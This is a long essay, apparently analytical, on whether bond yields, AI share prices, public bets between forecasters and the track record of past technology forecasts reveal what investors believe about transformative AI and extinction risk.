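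Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The price of insurance against an American government default hardly changed around the releases. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between its yields and those of company bonds should have widened after good news, but it didn't. Kung, Lustig and Paron could answer that they expect most of the benefit to come from lower inflation and smaller risk premiums, which wouldn't show up in the price of default insurance. But as Christensen and Rudebusch note, lower inflation and smaller risk premiums would not lower the natural rate, and their estimates of it fell too.

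None of these explanations shows why yields didn't rise when Metaculus forecasts moved later. The releases may not have been bad news. Metaculus also has a forecast of whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases, that probability rose three times and fell once, with an average increase of 0.5 percentage points. It rose by an average of 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% by autumn 2023.

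### How competition for wealth could raise rates

A year before he argued that AI could lower interest rates, Maresca built the model in which households compete for shares of future AI labour, and it gave the opposite result. When transformative AI arrives in this model, it replaces all human workers, and growth in productivity jumps to 30% a year. Each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to

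(its capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more. If λ is 4, it gets 46% more.

Every household builds up capital to get a larger share, so none increases its share, and they all give up consumption for nothing. Lenders also give up the chance to buy capital with the money they lend, so they demand a higher interest rate. The table gives first-year rates under two forecasts of when the AI will arrive.

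| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Competition raises short-term rates the most, because someone who lends for even one year might miss the moment when the AI arrives. Short-term rates have not come close to the levels this competition would produce, so investors don't seem to expect it soon.

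The model starts with households saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on the assumption that only capital, such as company shares, gives a household a claim on AI labour. If government bonds did so too, lenders would not need extra interest to hold them, and the extra saving would lower interest rates along with the return on capital. The same fear of being left behind could therefore raise or lower rates, depending on which assets people expect to give them that claim when AI arrives.

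### What AI share prices show

An ordinary business boom could justify the high share prices of AI companies. Suppose a chip maker earns $4 a share and its shares cost $100. If its profits triple within five years and then stop growing, the profits after year five alone would be worth about $102 a share today to an investor who requires an 8% annual return.

High prices may also be a bubble, in which people buy mainly because they expect to sell for more. A bubble is hard to distinguish from a reasonable forecast, especially because high prices can help create the conditions that justify them. In Caballero's account, rising share prices make the wealthy save more, the extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates support both the share prices and further investment in AI. If investors lose confidence, this process can reverse.

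Another possibility is that people buy AI shares as insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper he says AI largely wrote, Andrew Chen argues that AI shares could become more valuable because of the danger of an AI disaster that leaves most people poorer while some assets continue to pay.

Consider a worker who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve her income next year. An AI company's share will be worth $500 if that happens and $50 if it doesn't, so on average it will be worth $95. If σ is 1, halving her income doubles the value of an extra dollar to her. Ignoring impatience, she would therefore pay up to

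0.1 × 2 × $500 + 0.9 × $50 = $145

The extra $50 is the price of insurance. She would also pay $1.10 for a bond that will certainly pay her $1, because she might need that dollar badly. Fear of this kind of disaster could therefore raise share prices and lower bond yields at the same time. The insurance is useless against extinction, and it works only if she can buy shares in the companies that gain.

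Event studies haven't shown which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more around model releases than around random dates, apart from brief periods early in the window. Björkegren found some signs that the shares of large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but many of the differences were statistically insignificant, and some disappeared or reversed when he included 2025. Shareholders may learn more on dates other than model releases, such as when a company reports quarterly results or when, as in January 2025, a competitor's model makes them doubt how many chips the industry will need.

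### Which prices can still separate belief from disbelief

The table sets out what prices should look like under different expectations, according to the models above.

| What investors expect | Long-term real yields | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Large profits for AI companies, ordinary growth | Ordinary | High |
| Explosive growth that most people share | Very high | Could go either way |
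| Very fast growth whose gains go to a few | Ordinary or low | Probably high |
| Lost income for most people, without extinction | Low | High if those companies gain |
| Extinction within a few decades | Very high | Low |

If investors expect AI to be a profitable but otherwise normal technology, we should see ordinary real yields and high AI share prices. We could see the same combination if they expect AI to transform the economy but leave most people behind, so we can't tell from these yields and share prices which outcome they expect.

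The models of inequality and saving considerably weaken the argument that low rates show investors don't expect transformative AI. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that investors do expect it, and that yields would certainly be ordinary if they didn't. If there is only a 5% chance that yields would be ordinary when investors expect transformative AI, then seeing ordinary yields lowers your estimate from 40% to about 3%. If you take the models seriously and raise the 5% to 50%, your estimate falls only to 25%.

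Ordinary bond yields are better evidence that investors don't expect extinction than that they don't expect transformative AI. In all the models where AI lowers interest rates, people survive and still want money. If investors expected a 5% risk of extinction each year, long-term real rates should be about five percentage points higher, however unequally the gains from AI were shared beforehand.

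The event studies suggest, more narrowly, that some bond investors pay attention to AI. If the results hold up, these investors' behaviour is more informative than that of the fund manager who has never considered the subject. But a small change to an ordinary growth forecast could explain a movement of ten basis points, so it doesn't show that they expect anything transformative.

Very high real yields would be much harder to explain unless investors expected transformative AI. If inflation-linked bonds yielded 8% or 10% in several countries with sound public finances, investors would have to expect AI to bring shared explosive growth or extinction, or expect a scramble for wealth before it arrived.

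## Why a correct forecast can fail to move prices

Bond yields could also stay at ordinary levels because the traders who expect transformative AI can't push them up, or see no point in trying. A trader may run out of money before her forecast comes true, and she may doubt that she could use her winnings. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

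### Right too early

Textbook arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and simultaneously selling it where it is expensive, which guarantees a profit and requires no capital. Shleifer and Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that real arbitrage nearly always requires capital and involves risk.

In the first example in "The Limits of Arbitrage", a contract for German government bonds sells for 240,000 marks in London, and an identical one sells for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits 6,500 marks as security. The two prices must meet in the end, so she will profit if she can wait. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she must deposit another 5,000 marks there. If she doesn't have the money, she must close the trade at a loss, even though the price gap is twice as large as when she started.

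Most of the money that professional traders invest belongs to clients who don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it. After a bad year, the clients can't tell whether the trader was unlucky or incompetent, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of their money. Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage. It leaves traders with the least money to invest when prices are furthest from their true value.

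In their numerical example, an asset is worth $1, but pessimistic sellers have pushed its price down to $0.90, even though fund managers who know its value have spent all their money on it. The sellers then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to $0.76. The managers lose 15% of their money, and their clients withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. The potential gain from holding the asset has risen from 11% to 31%, but the managers have to sell some of it.

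The withdrawals have little effect on the price in this example. Without them the price would have been $0.77, and if the managers could have replaced their losses it would have been $0.80. Most of the error remains because the managers never had enough money to correct it.

Shleifer and Vishny grant that clients may be slow to leave, that some funds forbid withdrawals for one to three years, and that outsiders can bring in new money. They doubt any of this helps much in extreme cases. Lenders can demand repayment at once, and traders who know one market rarely have the reputation to raise money for another. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, even when clients agree to leave their money in for a fixed period.

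### The bet against long-dated bonds

A trader who expects interest rates to rise can borrow a long-dated government bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back later for less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest doing this with a fund that holds long-dated American inflation-linked bonds. The fund has a duration of 20 years, which means its price falls by about 20% if interest rates rise by one percentage point. A three-point rise would cut its price by about 60%.

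That rule of thumb exaggerates the effect of large changes. A bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. Chow and his co-authors note that a more careful estimate would have to allow for this.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance each year that investors will wake up to AI and push long-term rates up by three points. Keeping the bet open costs her 2% a year in fees and lost interest. Using the 60% figure, her expected gain is

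0.10 × 60% − 2% = 4% a year

With the 44% figure it is only 2.4%. Yields can easily move by a point in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and each such move costs or earns her about 20%. If these swings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, she has about a one in six chance of losing more than a fifth of the money in her first year, which is more likely than the event she is betting on happening in that year. There is also a 59% chance that five years will pass without it, and few clients would wait that long.

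She would be safer betting her own money, but she still shouldn't bet much of it. A standard rule is to bet a share of wealth equal to the expected gain divided by the product of the return's variance and the investor's risk aversion. The standard deviation of the return, including the chance of the big rise, is about 27%. With a typical risk aversion of 3, she should bet against bonds worth about 18% of her wealth. If she had $1 million, she would sell about $180,000 of bonds and expect to make around $7,000 a year.

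AI news could also move prices against a trader who bets that yields will rise. Yields fell around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, and such a bet loses about 2% when yields fall by ten basis points. In the Maresca model described by Marginal Revolution, AI that can do most human work lowers interest rates, so the trader could predict its arrival perfectly and still lose money.

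The bet has probably made money since the forum post appeared. The 30-year real yield rose 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, which would have earned about 23% before costs. But AI may not have caused that rise, so a trader who made this bet because of AI may just have been lucky.

These modest returns seem hard to square with Chow and colleagues' claim that $1 trillion is lying on the table. They reached that figure in three steps:

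1. Privately held American government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of four years.
2. A three-point rise in rates would therefore reduce their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion.
3. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of this sensitivity. If only long-term rates rose, the loss would be a little over $1 trillion, which they rounded down.

The trillion dollars is what bondholders would lose if rates rose, and no trader could collect all of it. Traders would have to sell every long-dated bond at today's price, but their selling would push the price down long before they finished. They would also profit only if rates rose. At a 10% chance a year, even the full trillion has an expected value of $100 billion a year before costs, spread over a very large amount of risky trading. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge that the bet is not a free lunch.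 That much money gives a large fund a very good reason to research the question, but it is a weaker reason to think that the price must already be right.

### Winnings that nobody can use

Three months after the forum post, Jakob (2023) raised a different objection in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis). Jakob argued that even a trader who is sure that transformative AI is near has no reason to bet on it, because by the time it arrives she will be either dead or so rich that the winnings will hardly matter.

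Jakob reasons backwards from the arrival of transformative AI. An investment that pays $100 the day after the AI arrives is of no use to whoever owns it on the last ordinary day, so nobody who understands this would buy it the day before, or the day before that. A trader can cash in a bet on interest rates earlier, but only if rates rise early. Jakob therefore sees such a bet as a wager that most consumers will recognise what is coming and save less, soon enough for the trader to enjoy the profits.

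Believers should spend more now, on this view, but few would spend enough to affect interest rates. Suppose a woman has $3 million to last her fifty years, or $60,000 a year, and thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. If σ is 1 and her savings earn no interest, her best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for five years and, if she survives, about $55,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan would benefit her only as much as a permanent 3% increase in spending. If she had to borrow the extra money at 10% interest, most of that benefit would disappear.

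If 10,000 people each saved about $50,000 less a year, annual world saving would fall by about $500 million, out of at least $25 trillion. If ten million people did so, it would fall by about 2%. Jakob likewise estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before interest rates moved. He concludes that rates reflect the views of well-off consumers in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

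The original post had already replied that a trader only needs the price to correct before the AI arrives, and that prices can change quickly once other investors see the evidence. According to Chow and colleagues, someone who gives Jakob's reason for not betting must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that the forces pushing markets towards the right price are weak.

In the bond example, the trader needs at least a 3.3% chance each year that rates will jump in time, because a 3.3% chance of a 60% gain just covers her 2% costs. She could be certain that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and still decline the bet if she thought the chance of other investors noticing beforehand was below 3.3% a year. Her decision depends on what she expects other investors to believe, which could be quite different from what she believes about AI.

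The correction could fail to come in time if the AI gives no warning. Belief might also spread to everyone open to the idea and then stop for years, as a commenter on the forum post suggested. Traders who had already bet would then have nobody left to push rates higher, and anyone who foresaw this would not bet. Even if the correction came, it might come too late to be much use to traders. The same commenter imagined having an eight-figure fortune and only three years of normal life left. People who come to believe in transformative AI might also push rates down by saving more, because they fear losing their jobs.

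Money is less certain to lose its importance amid abundance than after extinction. If wealth at the time of the invention determines a household's share of the AI systems, as Maresca assumes in his earlier model, an extra dollar could be more valuable than ever. Jakob accepts that savings might still matter in some futures. An investor who expects such a future has a good reason to bet on AI, but she would probably buy shares in AI companies rather than bet against bonds.

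### Too little money, or too little study

Several commenters on the forum post doubted that the people who set bond prices had considered transformative AI. One guessed that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no estimate of its probability, and that the few traders who had made one controlled too little money to affect prices. Another argued that even investors with $1 trillion who expected human-level AI could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries at current prices, and that if they tried to buy more, a larger group of sceptics would sell to them.

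Financial firms also divide up their work in a way that leaves nobody responsible for judging such forecasts. When some commenters pointed out that people at Jane Street, a large trading firm, read forums where members discuss AI risk, another replied that nobody there could use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might last years. An employee who wanted to make that bet would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix on share prices wrote that traders are paid to find shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, even though a client might want to know before deciding how much to save.

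In reply, the economists argued that the most knowledgeable traders can set the price even if almost nobody else agrees with them, because they have the most to gain from trading. Prices can also move with very little trading, as Milgrom and Stokey showed. And the arguments about transformative AI were public, so a trader who ignored them would have been passing up a chance to make money.

This reply is convincing if other investors have missed the evidence and would accept it once they saw it. It is much less convincing if they have seen the argument and rejected it, because they would then gladly take the other side of every bet. By the rule that gave 18%, believers would need about $5.4 trillion of their own money to bet against $1 trillion of bonds, and they would be taking the most risk the rule allows.

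Investment in AI has grown enormously since that debate. A commenter in early 2023 put Nvidia's value at $400 billion. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 it was worth more than $4 trillion, and the large technology companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI infrastructure. It is no longer plausible that too little money follows AI, or that professional investors ignore it.

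But investors can study AI closely without considering transformative AI. An analyst who values Nvidia needs to forecast only a few years of chip sales, and her employer is unlikely to pay her to study explosive growth. So the part of the objection about analysts' work still partly holds for long-dated bonds.

Believers may still control too little money to move bond prices, even if their shares have done very well. Suppose they owned $10 billion of AI shares in early 2023 and those shares rose tenfold, as Nvidia did. They would now have $100 billion and, by the same rule, would bet against about $18 billion of bonds, or about 0.1% of the $17 trillion market that Chow and his co-authors described.

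The rise in AI shares doesn't clearly support the economists either. If Nvidia's shares were much too cheap in early 2023, the most knowledgeable traders had failed to correct the price of one of the easiest assets to buy. If the price was right at the time, the company must have later done better than investors expected.

### Bets on the end of the world

People who disagree about AI can also bet with each other directly. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* suggests that anybody with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a product that would pay out as the world realised, too late, what AI was about to do. Most people who expect this don't have that much money. The product would also be complicated and expensive, and the buyer would have to trust the bank to pay during a catastrophe.

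An ordinary bet on extinction makes no sense, because anyone who bet on it and won could never collect. The economist Bryan Caplan's solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Caplan (2017) announced in January of that year that he had just sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan set out the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world using an AI under their control, but not if they build one with good intentions and it escapes their control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that heir has inherited more than $200 from him.

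Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has since made two similar bets. The terms of the first appear in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Caplan (2026) announced the second in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. All three bets are in effect loans that the person predicting catastrophe won't have to repay if the prediction is right.

| Believer and sceptic | Sceptic pays now | Believer repays, plus inflation | Deadline | Interest rate after inflation |
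|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Colbourn and a forum member | €10,000, to PauseAI | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 20% a year |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | More than 19% a year |

If you ignore the wait, a believer who gets $100 now and repays $200 later breaks even when the chance of doom is 50%. Allowing for the wait lowers this figure. At 2% real interest, $100 in 2017 would grow to $129 by 2030, so if Yudkowsky valued those two sums equally, he would break even at a 35% chance of doom. The same calculation for Caplan's bet with Colbourn gives about 46%, because the wait is much shorter.

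These figures don't measure what either side believes. Caplan regarded the first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money elsewhere. If he could earn only 2% elsewhere, he should have accepted the bet even if he thought there was a 20% chance of doom. He also said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect if it did. Yudkowsky had a motive besides money. He joked that he was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

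A believer can also refuse such a bet for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. An ordinary bank loan has the same attraction as Caplan's offer, because she won't have to repay either one if everyone is dead. If she can borrow at 3% after inflation, she has no financial reason to borrow from Caplan at 5.5%, even if she is certain the world will end. The bet helps her only if she has no savings to spend instead and can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

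In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. He still agreed to pay more than that. He seems to have cared about publicity too, because he thought a bet against someone outside his own circle would send a stronger signal. The sceptic in such a bet has to trust someone who expects the world to end to keep enough money to repay it, which is a good reason to keep the stakes small. Paying the stake as a donation reduced this problem.

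Caplan thinks believers who took their view seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claims to do this. This is some evidence that few of them are close to certain, but only weak evidence against their believing the odds are even, because the woman with $3 million gained little by changing her plans.

Suppose 10% of people who expect doom would accept a bet like Caplan's, compared with 1% of other people. A refusal then multiplies the odds that somebody expects doom by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, while an acceptance multiplies them by ten.

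Bets on growth avoid most of these difficulties, because the winner will be alive to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that five people made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will win $240,000 if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise they will pay $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. A recovery from a deep recession doesn't count, and AI systems aren't included in the population figures. Nobody has set money aside, so each side is relying on the other's reputation.

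The odds of four to one imply a 20% chance of such growth if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whoever wins. But people who bet on fast growth would probably be richer if they won, and so would value the winnings less. If σ is 1, they would need a probability of about 22% to break even if they were 15% richer, and 33% if they were twice as rich. The effect may be smaller for MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity.

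A single bet can also cover both good and bad outcomes. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan will judge whether it has, so Karnofsky has to trust Caplan's honesty as well as his own forecast.

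## How forecasts that went unheeded have turned out

Most forecasts about AI can't be checked for years, but many older forecasts of world-changing technology have already come true or failed. They are skewed evidence of how often informed people were right not to act, because we remember the forecasts that came true better than the ones that failed. For example, there are several biographies of the physicist who foresaw nuclear energy, but nobody writes one about a person whose predicted technology never arrived.

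In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser similarly observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting usually list a few forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

Suppose somebody recorded 200 forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out, and 40 came true. Informed people did nothing about 20 of the 40 true forecasts and 152 of the 160 false ones. The likelihood ratio of inaction is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so learning that informed people did nothing about a forecast lowers the probability that it is true from 20% to about 12%. A historian who collected only the 20 true forecasts that people ignored would make the experts look foolish, and might conclude that inaction is no evidence of whether a forecast is true. Another historian could use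 the 152 false ones to argue that informed people are almost never wrong.

A fair sample would include every forecast that a certain kind of person made in a certain period, including the forgotten ones. Each forecast would need a date and a claim precise enough to check. Somebody who didn't know the outcome would also have to record whether informed people had seen the evidence and what they did about it. The large studies of past forecasts partly meet the first two conditions, but they don't record who acted. We can therefore use the best-known cases to learn how inaction can mislead people judging a forecast, but not to estimate how often it does.

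### When doing nothing was a mistake

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". A report of the speech in *The Times* annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who soon thought of a way to do it. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the first reaction would set off two more, those would set off four, and the number of reactions would keep doubling. Eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in about a kilogram of uranium.

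Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he couldn't find the right element, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it drop the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up an experiment in which neutrons had split uranium.

Rutherford knew that nuclei held enormous energy, and his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. But in 1933, nobody had found a reaction that multiplied neutrons. In the earlier formula, e₁ was low, so physicists' inaction was weak evidence against nuclear energy. They moved quickly once the evidence existed. Several laboratories repeated the Berlin experiment within weeks of hearing about it in January 1939, and the first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942. Rutherford was right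 about every method he knew of but wrongly assumed that no others would be found.

Investors had warnings before the First World War. In the 1890s the Polish banker Jan Bloch predicted that a war between the great powers would become a stalemate of entrenched armies and end in bankruptcy and famine. Europe then had several diplomatic crises between 1905 and 1913. Even so, the historian Niall Ferguson found in a 2006 article, *Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution and the Outbreak of the First World War*, that political events moved bond prices in London much less after 1880 than before. He considers several explanations, including the gold standard and healthier government budgets, but none explains how slowly the market reacted in 1914. A Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June. Bond prices didn't fall sharply until late July,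 and the London Stock Exchange closed on the 31st.

Investors may have stayed calm in 1914 partly because each earlier crisis had ended without a general war. Anyone who sold in a panic in 1911 or 1912 would have regretted it, and by 1914 investors had learned to ignore this kind of news. Their calm could also have been reasonable, because a war can break out even when an efficient market has given it a small probability. One war isn't enough evidence to tell whether investors were mistaken or unlucky.

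The evidence was much more public in early 2020. China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January. Eight days later, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung estimated in *The Lancet* that infections there were doubling every 6.4 days, and warned that large outbreaks in other major cities could become inevitable. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February and then fell 34% in less than five weeks.

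Investors had partly reacted to the virus. Share prices fell by about 3% in the second half of January, roughly what we would expect if investors saw a 10% chance of a 34% fall. Prices then rose by 5% to the February peak, perhaps because the outbreak in China seemed to be slowing. The index was back at that peak by August, after governments and central banks had spent heavily to support the economy. Someone who held her shares for those six months would have lost nothing, so investors misjudged the pandemic far more than they misjudged what companies would be worth afterwards.

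Official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for years. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. *The Economist* reported in June 2024 that the world had passed this figure in 2016 and reached 1,419 gigawatts in 2023. The agency's projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 34% a year. Greenpeace, a campaign group with an obvious interest in the answer, had projected 921 gigawatts by 2030, which was also too low.

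The agency could have extended the trends in costs and installations, which had held for decades. In its defence, it presents its projections as scenarios based on government policy, not as predictions. Policy kept changing, and German subsidies and Chinese factories helped make solar panels cheap. So the optimistic forecast came true partly because some governments and companies did act on it.

### When doing nothing was right

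Herbert Simon was as well placed as anybody to judge the future of AI when he predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic, and he later won a Nobel prize in economics. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

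Simon was misled by real evidence. Early programs did well at logic and board games, which educated people find hard, and he expected other abilities to follow. Recognising a face or walking across a cluttered room proved much harder for machines. Employers who went on training workers in the 1960s were right to do so. The American government had also set up a commission on automation, which reported in 1966 that technology would eliminate particular jobs but not work in general.

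In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Power companies kept buying meters, and they were right to, even though the technology arrived. Nuclear reactors now produce about a fifth of American electricity, but they are expensive to build, and someone would have to pay for the plants and power lines even if the fuel were free. The companies did act on a more modest version of the forecast. They ordered about 250 reactors and later cancelled more than a hundred.

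Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time. In a 1995 *Wired* survey, Drexler predicted that the first one would be built in 2015, but none had been built by the end of that year. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. When the American government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, most of the money went to chemistry and new materials. A committee of the National Academies reviewed Drexler's idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably what such machines would achieve.

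### How many forecasts come true?

The larger studies avoid some of the selection problem by checking every usable forecast in a set of documents. Carie Mullins led one for the American defence department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing. The published version of this work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that only two of nine characteristics made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

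Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports. She counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a twenty-year forecast made in 1980 succeeded if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. Of the 435 forecasts she checked, 152 succeeded, or 35%.

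| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The low figure for expert opinion is less general than it looks, because all but one of those forecasts came from a single survey in 1964. Mullins claims that every method beat a random guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. But her test counts a method as better than guessing unless it is clearly worse, so the test can't support her claim for expert opinion.

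Unlike the earlier study, this one found that how far ahead a forecast looked made no difference to its chance of success. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36% of the time. The 30% rule probably helps explain this, because it gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window.

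Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, warns against drawing major conclusions from it. He complains, among other things, that this kind of research counts easy and hard forecasts the same. A 1980 report predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, but simply extending growth of 1.8% a year would have given 6.4 billion. The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she gave each forecast a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each 90%. Many forecasts are also too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a chess computer or a machine that does everything.

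The accuracy of forecasts has also varied by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967. Albright reports that fewer than half had happened by the end of the century. About 80% of those in computing and communications had, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He attributes the difference to falling costs and rising performance, which were already visible in computing in 1967.

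Studies of individual futurists disagree more sharply. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky describes a study he commissioned from the research firm Arb, which scored predictions in the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their published non-fiction, for every prediction it could find. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and about 35% of Heinlein's. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a different group and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luu considers futurists' overall record quite bad and treats it as evidence against today's attempts to predict the distant future.

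These scores probably differ because the graders chose different people and marked them differently, but they are still useful as a rough starting point. If you know only that a futurist has made a dated prediction, a probability between 5% and 50% is easier to defend than one near zero or near certainty. That range is too wide to settle an argument about AI, and it doesn't yet account for whether informed people acted on the prediction.

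Researchers agree more about which part of a forecast tends to go wrong. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, which offers impressions rather than a count, likewise says that futurists have been good at judging what is feasible, but often too early with their dates and poor at predicting social consequences. It adds that educated people have nearly always underrated what technology would make possible. However, Mullins found no general tendency for long-range forecasts to be early or late. She could measure this only for events that had happened, so her figures would leave out a forecast that was a century too early.

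### Twenty years away

Forecasts of human-level AI have often put it about twenty years away, as Simon's did. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the forecast, whichever decade that was. A forecaster has good reason to choose such a date, because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that few of them will remember who made the forecast when it arrives.

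The paper also said that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, reported in 2016 that this comparison, which is separate from the clustering finding, rested on a spreadsheet error, and that both of the paper's authors agreed.

The clustering can arise from sound reasoning. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will give it even odds of arriving within twenty years. If it hasn't arrived a year later and they still put the annual chance at 3.4%, they will again give it even odds of arriving within twenty years. Someone who held this view in 1965 should have seen a 20% chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI. Forty-seven years of failed forecasts should therefore have made people more doubtful of the 3.4% figure, but not certain that it was wrong.

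### Grading a forecast before its date

A twenty-year forecast can be checked sooner if it also says what should happen along the way. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, lays out such steps in unusual detail. In it, AI systems take over all coding work in early 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year.

In early 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of AI 2027’s authors, graded its predictions for 2025. They concluded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their method is to write down a detailed path, compare it with later events, and speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match.

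OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted.

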